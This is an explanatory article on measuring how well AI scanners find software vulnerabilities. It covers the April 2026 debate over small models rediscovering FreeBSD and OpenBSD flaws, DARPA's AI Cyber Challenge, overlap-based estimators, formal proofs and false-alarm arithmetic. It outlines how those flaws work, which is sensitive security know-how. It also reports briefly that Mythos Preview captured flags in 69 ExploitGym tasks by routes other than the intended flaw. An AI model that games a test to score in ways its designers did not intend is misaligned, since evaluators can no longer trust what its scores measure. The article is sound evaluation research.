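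A team can check its ratings by running agents on a random sample of the low-rated files. If a sample of 200 out of 10,000 files produced one true vulnerability, the best guess would be that the same system could find about 50 in the whole group. An estimate based on one finding is uncertain, but it is better than assuming zero.

A team can also have a conventional program-analysis tool choose the targets. Such a tool can list from the source code every web address that an application answers, or every function that receives network data, and the harness then sends an agent to each. The team can use the list as the denominator for coverage and see which items no agent has opened. The list is only as complete as the tool's rules, though, and may omit routes that the program creates while running.

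A team can also use a cheaper model to examine every file. Suppose the high-rated files contain half the flaws. An expensive model that reads only those files and recognises 70% of their flaws finds 35% of the total. A cheap model that reads every file only has to recognise 35% of the flaws to match it, if the team can cope with the extra false reports. In April 2026, people argued about whether cheap models recognise that many.

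### The April 2026 dispute over small models

The argument concerned two old flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. The simpler one was in the network file system code of FreeBSD, an operating system. One function copied data from a network packet, without checking its length, into a 128-byte buffer that had only 96 bytes left. The packet could supply up to 400 bytes, so an attacker could overwrite 304 bytes of neighbouring memory.

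The other flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When parts of a transmission go missing, OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could set the start about two billion positions away, which makes the subtraction OpenBSD uses to compare positions overflow. OpenBSD would then treat the start as both before the gap and after the latest data. It would delete the only gap on the list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash. To explain the flaw fully, a model has to connect the missing check, the overflow and the crash.

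On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He had extracted the vulnerable functions and sent them to eight small or cheap models, with no tools and one request each. All eight found the FreeBSD overflow, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full explanation of the OpenBSD flaw, and Qwen3 32B classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

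The prompts included context, which for FreeBSD was that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length came from the packet. Some prompts also contained hints, such as an instruction to consider wraparound, the overflow in the OpenBSD flaw. Fort called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan.

Two days later he added a test prompted by a reader. He gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they correctly called it safe in only 6 of 18 runs. All six had found the flaw in the unrepaired version every time. Three of them reported a vulnerability whether or not there was one, so their perfect detection record is very weak evidence that they can recognise this flaw.

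Fort's *System Over Model* (14 April) answered the objection that he had shown the models where to look. He built a simple scanner that puts every file in a codebase through the same steps. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, a second request prompts a search for flaws, and several rounds of review remove the weak reports. In a trial on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. In 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file, they correctly reported no such flaw.

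GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in both tests, found the flaw in the isolated function three times out of three, but it also raised a false alarm on the repaired version every time. In the scanner, it found the flaw twice and raised no false alarms. The harness seems to have reduced detection a little and improved precision a lot, although three runs are too few to measure either.

Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model, to run the scanner over about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review, and he examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating a memory flaw that appeared to be 26 years old.

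Fort argues that finding the original flaw in its own file is equivalent to finding it in a scan of the whole kernel, because the scanner treats each file separately. That holds for examination and recognition but is less certain for the final factor, because a true report also had to rank in the top 30 to 40 to get his attention, and he doesn't say where this one would have ranked.

In *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by asking them to find a vulnerability without hints. For each flaw, every model ran eight times on the whole file and eight times on only the function containing the flaw. On whole files, the models almost never gave the right function as their main finding. On the FreeBSD function alone, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the problem in all eight runs.

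Semgrep's article also describes a third level of help, a precise account of how the flaw works, which Semgrep did not test. Semgrep describes AISLE's first experiment this way, but the description fits the OpenBSD prompt better than the FreeBSD one. Most of Semgrep's runs on the OpenBSD function found the missing check and the crash but missed the overflow that Fort's hint pointed to, while the FreeBSD flaw could be found without a hint.

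| Experiment | Given to the models | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, 7 April | The function, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Fort, 14 April | The whole file, with a briefing and review | 13 of 18 runs | No result given |
| Semgrep, 17 April | The whole file | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs, in part |
| Semgrep, 17 April | The function | 31 of 32 runs, leaving out DeepSeek R1 | 4 of 40 runs in full |

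(Semgrep's figures for DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD function contradict one another. Two of the four full explanations of the OpenBSD flaw also came from DeepSeek, and one of those two ended by concluding that the code was safe.)

In whole-file tests, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of Fort's runs but only two of Semgrep's eight. Fort's harness added a briefing and prompts tuned for memory errors. The scoring also differed, as Semgrep gave little credit when a model named something else first. Opus 4.6 did so in seven of its eight FreeBSD runs before naming the right function, and a scanner that keeps every report would have kept those later reports. The choice of harness also seems to matter for the OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, but The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the model reproduced it in all three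 runs for another company, Vidoc.

Later attempts by outsiders had mixed results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but clearbluejar qualified that result after a rerun. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a more elaborate harness that reproduced Anthropic's findings with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, and found new zero-days. These results support Pesoli and colleagues' view that the capability belongs to the whole pipeline, not just the model.

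Fort's experiments measured whether cheap models recognise a flaw in code already selected for them, while Semgrep's measured how much recognition drops when the model has to find the function in a file unaided. Semgrep concludes that software should narrow the search before the model starts. This is sensible advice, but its test had a perfect filter because the researchers already knew which function to extract.

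Neither company could compare its models with Mythos Preview on equal terms. Anthropic reported that its OpenBSD campaign took about a thousand runs, but not how many of them started from the relevant file and missed the flaw, so Mythos Preview's success rate on that file is unknown. Eight misses in a row are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a 30% chance of finding the flaw in each run would still miss all eight times about 6% of the time.

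Fort's later reply, *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three CVEs each for Anthropic and AISLE in the same FreeBSD release cycle. This is good evidence that AISLE's system finds real flaws in hard targets, but it doesn't show what either side spent, how many flaws both missed, or how much of the work the models did. Epoch AI has a similar difficulty interpreting the surge in vulnerabilities reported after Mythos Preview's launch, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time.

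### Known flaws as a test

Semgrep objects that rediscovering a known flaw proves little unless the tester reports how many false alarms the method raised and whether it works on other flaws. Memorisation is a separate problem, as it was for Astra on ExploitBench. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They turned to zero-days partly to avoid this.

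Hindsight can distort a test even if the model has not memorised the answer, because testers who know the answer choose the target, write the prompt and decide when to stop adjusting the harness. The choice of flaw can matter even more. When Fort retested the 26-year-old FreeBSD flaw that his scanner had discovered, six models found it in 17 of 19 runs. On a set of OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier, the same scanner reliably found only a handful. The FreeBSD result benefits from the same selection effect as HoF-Bench.

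These objections rule out reading a reproduction rate as a discovery rate, but they matter much less for comparisons between models. In a zero-day search, the total number of flaws is unknown, and a fair rematch is difficult because maintainers fix what the first model finds. With known flaws, every model can be tested on the same code with the same budget and grader. On ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues gave all the models one harness and up to 300 turns per attempt. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model in that harness did so on any. The result does not show how well a model searches for flaws, but a gap that wide is hard to put down to luck. One model could still have an advantage because it remembers more about the flaws from its training data. To limit that, Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs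 that control digital money) that became public after every model's training data ended.

ExploitGym shows how the score on a controlled test can leave out a model's discoveries. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 of the benchmark's tasks, but used the supplied flaw in only 157. The other 69 rightly earn no credit, because succeeding another way doesn't measure the intended skill, but a defender would want a report on each of them.

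Known flaws are most useful to a defender when the tester varies how much code the model receives. Running the same model and harness on the same flaw, first with the function, then the file, then the whole codebase, shows where the chance of success drops. Semgrep's FreeBSD results give a rough idea of the first drop. Excluding DeepSeek R1, the models identified the flaw in 31 of 32 runs with the function and 2 of 32 with the file. The next step would be to start each model at the root of the codebase without naming a file. Neither Semgrep nor Fort ran that version with an agent that had to choose its own files.

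## Measuring the share of vulnerabilities found

When an agent chooses its own files, a team can still calculate search coverage from a log of what the agent opened. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires the total number of vulnerabilities in the code, including those nobody has found, and that number isn't known for any real codebase.

### Code examined, code executed and flaws found

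By coverage, programmers usually mean the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. (A branch is one of the routes a program can take at a decision.) This differs from both search coverage and recall. In the case of the FreeBSD flaw from the April dispute, an agent could examine the faulty line by reading the file, without running it. A test that sends a short packet would run the line, but the buffer overflows only if the packet supplies more than 96 bytes, so tests with short packets could run the whole function without exposing the flaw.

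A test with the right input can also miss a flaw if nothing detects the error. Fuzzers test a program with huge numbers of generated inputs and mostly look for crashes. They often use sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when it makes a particular kind of error, such as writing outside its memory. With the wrong sanitizer, a fuzzer can trigger a flaw without recording it. Logic bugs are a wider problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that shows one customer another customer's invoices keeps running normally.

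Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, report a case of complete search coverage with very low recall. They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. A conventional program first listed 8,115 places that might contain a flaw, and in eight of the ten scans a language model considered every one. Twenty-one vulnerabilities in that version have since become public, and a typical scan reported one of them, a recall of about 5%. Most of the 21 were in places that were not on the list.

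The researchers could calculate that 5% only because later disclosures gave them a total. A tester can also get a total by planting flaws, or estimate one from the overlap between scans. All three methods have biases, most of which make recall look higher than it is.

### Planted flaws: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java programs for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in the programs, and a system proved it had found one by submitting an input that made the program fail.

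The seven systems together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities. DARPA first gave the number planted as 70, which made the rate 77%. It later corrected that number to 63, according to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The correction raised the rate to 86%, although the number found had not changed. The same article states that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but the 43 they patched are 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found.

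A vulnerability counted toward the 86% recall if any of the seven teams found it, so a company that runs only one of these systems should expect a lower recall. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final. A fault kept Team Atlanta's winning system from working on any of the challenges in poi, a Java library that contained seven of the planted vulnerabilities.

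Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organisers and people from the winning team, tested in *SoK* how hard the planted vulnerabilities were to find. They ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the same programs. It found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only four of the 23 in Java, or 34 of the 63 overall.

The fuzzer had favourable conditions. The researchers ran it only on entry points that led to a planted vulnerability, with 16 processor cores for each entry point and up to six hours per attempt. They counted a vulnerability as found if any of three attempts succeeded. The competing systems divided their effort among as many as 55 entry points in a single project, so a plain fuzzer would probably have found fewer than 34 vulnerabilities in the competition. The test still shows that more than half of the vulnerabilities could be found without AI.

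The teams found 22 of the 29 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer could not find, or 76%. For a project that already uses a fuzzer, this is a better guide than 86%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this success to language models, which could read the code and build the complicated inputs that some of the vulnerabilities required, such as a valid PDF with an embedded form. However, 15 of the 22 were in challenges that gave the system a recent code change to search. The changes with planted vulnerabilities were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, so the system started with the approximate location of the vulnerability.

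By subtraction, the teams also missed two vulnerabilities that the fuzzer found, and neither the teams nor the fuzzer found another seven. Two of those seven were in curl, where the right input depended on cryptographic calculations that the language models kept getting wrong. The other five seem to be in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where one easily triggered flaw kept stalling the program before a test could reach the deeper ones. An unfixed flaw can block a defender's scanner in the same way.

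#### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

The organisers wrote most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand. They modelled them on old ones but made them new, so that language models could not have memorised them. In several other ways the set is unlike what a defender would face:

- Every planted vulnerability had to be reachable through an existing test entry point and cause a visible failure, which excludes many logic bugs.
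- The organisers made some vulnerabilities easy to find on purpose, including most of those in the network analyser Wireshark, because they wanted to test patching.
- Five of the 63 were the same mistake repeated within one function of shadowsocks-libev, a networking program.
- A few were artificial backdoors, and the word "flag" in the code gave them away.

The planted vulnerabilities were also new to the fuzzers. The programs came from OSS-Fuzz, which runs continuously, so many of the natural flaws that a fuzzer can find easily should already be gone. Planting puts easy flaws back into the code. The remaining natural flaws are probably harder to find on average, so recall on them is probably lower.

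The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java. They are good evidence that the systems work on natural flaws, but they cannot go into the 86%, because nobody knows how many natural flaws the programs contained. If the systems had found 86% of those too, there would have been only about 21 in all, which seems low for 24 projects with nearly ten million lines of code. (DARPA's figure of 54 million lines apparently counts the same code several times, since Wireshark alone has 4.9 million lines and appeared in seven challenges.)

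Zhang and colleagues count 25 unplanted vulnerabilities, while DARPA counts 18. The longer list includes several similar failures in PDFBox and three integer overflows in shadowsocks-libev, so the difference may come from how the two counts group related crashes. Planted vulnerabilities mostly avoid this problem because the organisers decide in advance what counts as one, although the change in their count from 70 to 63 shows that they can also miscount.

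### Later disclosures: an old version of wolfSSL

A tester can scan an old version of a program and check the results against the vulnerabilities disclosed since then, which arose naturally rather than being planted. Wu and colleagues at IBM Research used this method to test their scanner, BUGSTONE-E2E, on wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections.

BUGSTONE-E2E looks for repetitions of old mistakes. Its developers started with 19,325 high-severity CVEs from 2022 to 2026, traced 2,710 code changes that fixed one, and used language models to turn these into 1,033 search rules. One rule, based on 13 CVEs in different Python projects, looks for outside data that reaches a command line without proper quoting. A full scan has four stages:

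1. A parser lists every place in the code that matches a rule, without using a language model.
2. Simple checks remove matches that are clearly harmless.
3. A language model judges each remaining candidate by following the data and looking for safeguards.
4. Agents try to trigger each surviving flaw in a running copy of the program, and write patches for the flaws they can demonstrate.

The wolfSSL test counts reports from the third stage, before any attempt to trigger the reported bugs. Release notes for the next three versions of wolfSSL listed 68 CVEs, and Wu and colleagues located 64 of them in the old code. A system received credit for a CVE if it reported a problem in the function that the maintainers later fixed. The researchers also ran three other harnesses with default settings.

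| System | Model | CVEs found, of 64 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUGSTONE-E2E | GPT-5-mini | 33 | 52% |
| BUGSTONE-E2E, two configurations combined | GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2.5 | 35 | 55% |
| OpenAI's Codex security scan | GPT-5.5 | 22 | 34% |
| Anthropic's reference harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 23% |
| Visa's harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5% |
| All systems combined | | 43 | 67% |

The most successful configuration used a small, cheap model. The other harnesses found eight CVEs that BUGSTONE-E2E missed, and no system found the remaining 21. Four were in hand-written assembly code and a header file that none of the harnesses could parse. Another was the misuse of a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same encryption key. Detecting it requires comparing successive encryptions, but each BUGSTONE-E2E rule checks only one call in the code.

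The results depend heavily on how many known vulnerabilities the test includes. An earlier version used only nine, all from Anthropic's disclosure programme for Mythos, and both Anthropic's harness and Visa's scored zero. On the longer list of 64, they found 15 and 3 respectively. Even with 64 vulnerabilities, the top score of 52% has a margin of sampling error of about 12 percentage points either way.

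Some of BUGSTONE-E2E's lead may come from the scoring. Its two configurations made 103 and 70 reports, compared with 52 for Codex and at most 26 for each of the others. More reports mean more chances to name the right function for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues' automatic matching agreed with 59 of 63 decisions made by hand. BUGSTONE-E2E's rules could also have given it an advantage, because they come from CVEs up to 2026, a period that overlaps with the disclosures in the test. A rule derived from a wolfSSL fix would make the flaw that was fixed easy to find in the old version.

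The larger problem with this method is a selection effect like the one in HoF-Bench. The answer key contains only vulnerabilities that somebody found, disclosed and fixed by June 2026, so recall on all the flaws in wolfSSL is probably lower than the figures in the table. A scanner also gets no credit for a real vulnerability that nobody else has found yet, so the test can't measure precision.

### Estimating the total from overlap

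Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching more and seeing how many are marked. The same calculation can estimate the number of flaws in a codebase from two scans.

Suppose one scan finds 12 true vulnerabilities. A second, independent scan finds 10, including six of the first scan's 12. The second scan therefore found half of the vulnerabilities that the first scan found. If it also found half of those the first scan missed, its 10 are half of the total, and the codebase contains about 20. The two scans together found 16, so about four remain undiscovered.

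In general, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers that the two scans found, m the number that both found, and N the unknown total. Setting m/n₁ equal to n₂/N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

The estimate is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The code must not change between the scans. The team must recognise when two reports describe the same vulnerability and count only true vulnerabilities, since a false report that appears in only one scan makes the estimated total too high. The scans must also be independent, and every vulnerability must have the same chance of being found.

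The last assumption is badly wrong for AI scans, as the earlier results on uneven difficulty suggest. In a codebase with 100 vulnerabilities, a scanner might have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. Each scan would find 22 on average, and two scans would have about 16 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula would then give a total of about 30, so the team would think that each scan had found roughly three quarters of the vulnerabilities, when the true figure is 22%.

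If p is the chance that a scan finds a given vulnerability, the estimate comes out at about:

N × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so unequal chances always push the estimate down.

#### Chao's estimator

The statistician Anne Chao developed estimators that cope better with unequal chances. One of them, Chao2, uses several runs and concentrates on the rare finds. Let t be the number of runs, Q₁ the number of vulnerabilities that appeared in exactly one run, and Q₂ the number that appeared in exactly two. Then:

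number still unseen ≥ (t − 1)/t × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

The formula follows from the probabilities for a single vulnerability. If each run finds it with probability p, all t runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, exactly one run finds it with probability tp(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, and exactly two find it with probability ½t(t − 1)p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻². The square of the second probability divided by the third equals the first multiplied by a factor that depends only on t. If every vulnerability had the same p, the two sides of the formula would therefore be equal when calculated with expected numbers. When p varies, the right side is a lower bound on the left, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

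In the two-scan example, ten vulnerabilities appeared once and six appeared twice, so the formula gives ½ × 100/12, or about four unseen, as before. Its advantage comes with more runs. On the codebase with 20 easy and 80 hard vulnerabilities, ten runs would find about 52, 25 of them once and six twice. The formula adds about 48 unseen, giving the correct total of 100. It works here because the vulnerabilities still missing are all equally hard to find. If the codebase had contained another 100, each with a 0.01% chance of being found, the estimate would barely have changed.

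#### Good–Turing estimates in fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers use the same kind of information to decide when to stop. After n test inputs, they use the Good–Turing estimate, f₁/n, for the chance that the next input will reveal a new program behaviour. Here f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. The reasoning is that any of the n inputs could have come last, and it would then have revealed a new behaviour only if no other input had produced the same one. That is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

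*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) connects fuzzing to ecology by treating each test input as a captured animal and each behaviour, such as a route through the code or a crash at a certain place, as its species. If five behaviours have each appeared only once in a million inputs, the next input has about a five-in-a-million chance of showing a new one. When the fuzzer has found no errors, this estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, because any input that exposed an error would also show a new behaviour.

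The limit applies to the next input from the same fuzzer, not to one that an attacker builds by hand after reading the code. It also assumes random sampling, but modern fuzzers adjust their inputs based on what earlier ones revealed. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with AFL, a popular fuzzer of this type, for a combined 8.2 months. The errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew.

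Many species can remain undiscovered even when the chance of discovering a new one is low. A forest in which almost every insect belongs to a known species can still have thousands of rare species that nobody has caught. Böhme defines separate measures for the share of individuals whose species is already known and the share of species that are known.

### Ten identical scans of Pillow

The ten scans of Pillow that Wu and colleagues ran with BUGSTONE-E2E and GPT-5-mini provide a check on these estimates. All ten runs started with the same 8,115 candidates, so any difference between their results came from the language model's judgement. The researchers did not test whether the reported flaws were real, so the counts below are of reports, grouped by location in the code.

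Each run reported a similar number of locations, between 125 and 147, but not the same ones. Together the runs reported 243 different locations, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. A single run found 55% of the 243 on average, three runs found 76%, and five found 86%. Almost all the variation came from the model classifying the same code as a bug in one run and as harmless in another.

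The simple two-scan formula gives too low a total on this data. An average run reported 134 locations, and a second run added 32 new ones, so two runs had about 102 in common. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is therefore about 176, far below the 243 that ten runs reported. Some locations were much more likely to appear than others, as in the imaginary codebase.

Wu and colleagues used Chao2 to estimate that the scanner could report about 302 locations in this version of Pillow, of which the ten runs had found 80%. That total implies that about 23 locations appeared in exactly two runs. The runs made 1,343 reports, counting repeats, and 55 of these were of locations that appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore that only about 4% of the reports in an eleventh run would be new.

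A team that saw only these figures might conclude that it was nearly finished. The 21 vulnerabilities disclosed later tell a very different story:

| Stage | Disclosed vulnerabilities remaining, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Present in the scanned version | 21 |
| Matched by a search rule | 7 |
| Left after the simple checks | 5 |
| Reported in at least one of ten runs | 4 |
| Reported in a typical run | 1 |

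Ten runs together therefore had a recall of 19%. Fourteen of the vulnerabilities never matched a rule, eight of them because the scanner had no rule for that type of weakness. The simple checks then removed two more. These 16 never reached the language model, so running it more times could not have found them.

Runs can therefore agree with each other even when recall is low. As Wu and colleagues point out, the estimate of 302 covers only the locations that the scanner can report. A flaw that the scanner cannot report is never among the locations that appear once or twice, so it adds nothing to Chao's formula.

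Changing the model does not solve this if the rest of the system stays the same. Wu and colleagues gave the 8,115 candidates to six other models, including GPT-5.5. The ten GPT-5-mini runs had already reported 97% to 99% of what the stronger models in the comparison found. This agreement is weak evidence of coverage because all the models worked from the same list, which omitted 16 of the 21 disclosed vulnerabilities. A second scanner that chooses its targets differently would be a better check.

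A team can also look for gaps in the list directly by running only the first two stages on old versions of the project's code that contain known vulnerabilities, then counting how many of those vulnerabilities would reach the language model. These stages don't use a language model, so the check costs little to run. For Pillow, it would have exposed the problem before the first of ten scans.

### Agreement and recall across 24 configurations

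A larger study found the same gap between consistency and recall in scans that did more to check their reports. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on a real program that passes requests to language models. None of its vulnerabilities were public at the time. Each combination scanned the program twice. Removing duplicates and reviewing the reports left 265 distinct security flaws.

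The Jaccard index measures the agreement between two runs as the number of flaws both found divided by the number at least one found. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the combination. On average, a single run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the two runs of the same combination found together. The second range follows from the first, because if both runs find equally many flaws and the index is J, each run finds (1 + J)/2 of the combined set.

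For two equal runs, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of one run's recall is 2J/(1 + J). An index of 0.83 would imply that a single run finds 91% of all the flaws. But no combination found more than 160 of the 265 confirmed flaws (60%) in its two runs, so even the most consistent one must have missed at least 40% of them. Its two runs found and missed much the same flaws.

The count of 265 is also incomplete. The study's full list of confirmed findings includes another 65 entries, counting both security flaws and ordinary bugs, that none of these 48 runs reported. All the combinations used the same pattern-matching stage to choose about 150 files to investigate, so they may share blind spots, as the Pillow scans did. But 38 of the security flaws were each found by only one model, which is further evidence for mixing models.

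### Proof as a kind of coverage

For some properties, defenders can prove that no flaw remains instead of estimating the share found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. A computer checks each step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the model's judgement that the code is safe. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

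The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, and the proofs start from the same entry points that fuzzers use. There are 239 of these, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are more than 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

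The proofs concern the compiled code (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), so they also rule out crashes that a compiler might introduce. Within their limits, the proofs show that no such flaws remain, so recall does not need to be estimated.

The guarantee is fairly narrow, however. On average, the 123 libraries have fewer than two proved entry points each, and an application may call many other functions. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most computers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code. A defender would need to know how much of the guarantee applies to the version their customers run.

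The proved property also does not cover any flaw that lets the program exit normally. A library could use the same nonce twice or give a customer the wrong invoice and still satisfy the no-crash property. To rule out such flaws, somebody would have to state precisely what the program should do and then prove that it does it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing this specification is now the difficult part, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with such specifications, but the argument holds for any proof, because a program can violate a requirement that the specification omits and still pass.

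The model that a proof describes may also differ from the code. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated part of Anthropic's own software into a formal language and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider the bugs real and the method valuable, but a proof about a translation applies to the software only if the translation is faithful. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many things, and that verified systems can still have bugs. Böhme gives an example from July 2017, when a thief took $31 million from Ethereum users. The protocol had a formal proof that its cryptography was sound, but the thief exploited a flaw in the code that implemented the protocol.

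## False reports and the rarity of vulnerable code

High recall is of limited use if the true reports are buried among false ones. Vulnerable code is so rare that this happens easily.

### The base-rate calculation

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe items that a system reports as vulnerable. The items can be functions, files or code changes. Write π for the share of items that are vulnerable (the base rate), r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. True reports then make up πr of all the items scanned, and false reports make up (1 − π)f, so:

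precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a scan covers 10,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. With a recall of 70%, it finds 14 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also reports about 200 of the 9,980 safe functions. The scan's precision is therefore about 7%, and somebody has to review about 214 reports to find the 14 vulnerabilities.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Precision |
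|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 14 | 200 | 7% |
| 100% | 2% | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 14 | 50 | 22% |
| 70% | 0.05% | 14 | 5 | 74% |

Perfect recall would barely improve precision, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it more than tenfold. This follows from the ratio of true reports to false ones, which is π/(1 − π) multiplied by r/f, where π is the share of functions that are vulnerable, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. This codebase has 499 safe functions for each vulnerable one, so true reports outnumber false ones only if the system is more than 499 times as likely to report a vulnerable function as a safe one. At 70% recall, that requires a false-alarm rate below 0.14%.

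### Why balanced benchmarks hide the problem

On a benchmark where half the samples are vulnerable, the first scanner in the table would have a precision of 97%, and the last would have 99.9%. A buyer comparing those scores might not pay extra for the last scanner, even though it would produce five false reports on the 10,000 functions while the first would produce 200.

Small benchmarks also can't measure a false-alarm rate this low. If a scanner raises no false alarms on 100 safe functions, its true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which would put precision below 5% in the example. Showing that the rate is under 0.05% takes about 6,000 safe functions with no false alarms. A benchmark in which every task contains a flaw gives no information about the rate.

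Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is even more misleading. A scanner that never reports anything judges 99.8% of the functions in the example correctly, while the scanner that finds 14 vulnerabilities judges only 97.9% correctly. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) calls accuracy the least suitable metric for vulnerability detection.

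Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, measured the effect using more than a million code changes from the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, a video-processing library. They tested eight programs that predict whether a change introduces a vulnerability. Earlier evaluations had used only changes that introduced or fixed a vulnerability, in nearly equal numbers. Nguyen and colleagues added all the ordinary changes, which gave Linux 217 safe changes for each vulnerable one.

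The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall. On Linux, the average score fell from 0.805 on the balanced data to 0.016 on the realistic data. Part of this drop is automatic, because the score for random guessing also falls, from about 0.53 to 0.005. But JIT-Fine, the program that had done best on the balanced data, scored 0.005 on the realistic data, no better than guessing. Common remedies, such as training on extra copies of the vulnerable examples, did not help.

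These were older, specially trained predictors, so their scores are a poor guide to current language models, but the arithmetic applies to any system. Nguyen and colleagues cite a predictor, CodeJIT, that caught 80% of vulnerable changes with 90% precision. On a balanced set, those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 9%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, CodeJIT's precision on Linux would be about 4%, because vulnerable changes are much rarer there.

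### Eleven detectors on live projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested newer systems on whole projects. They compared five specialised detectors built around language models, four conventional code analysers and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. One test used 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types in C, C++ and Java. In the other, they looked for one type of flaw in the current version of each of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including five parts of the Linux kernel.

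On the known vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 72% and Codex 62%, far more than most of the specialised detectors. On the live projects, Li and colleagues took up to 300 reports from each system for each project. Of the 6,442 reports in this sample, 5,896 were false, or 92%. That average is dominated by the systems that produced the most reports, and the differences between systems are large:

| System | Type | False reports, C and C++ | False reports, Java |
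|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | General agent | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | General agent | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL | Conventional analyser | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | Conventional analyser | 100% | 93% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | Specialised detector | 95% | Not tested |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | Specialised detector | Not tested | 79% |
| LLMDFA with GPT-5.4 | Specialised detector | Not tested | 100% |

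(These percentages are shares of reports, so they equal 1 minus precision. They are not false-alarm rates, which are shares of safe code.)

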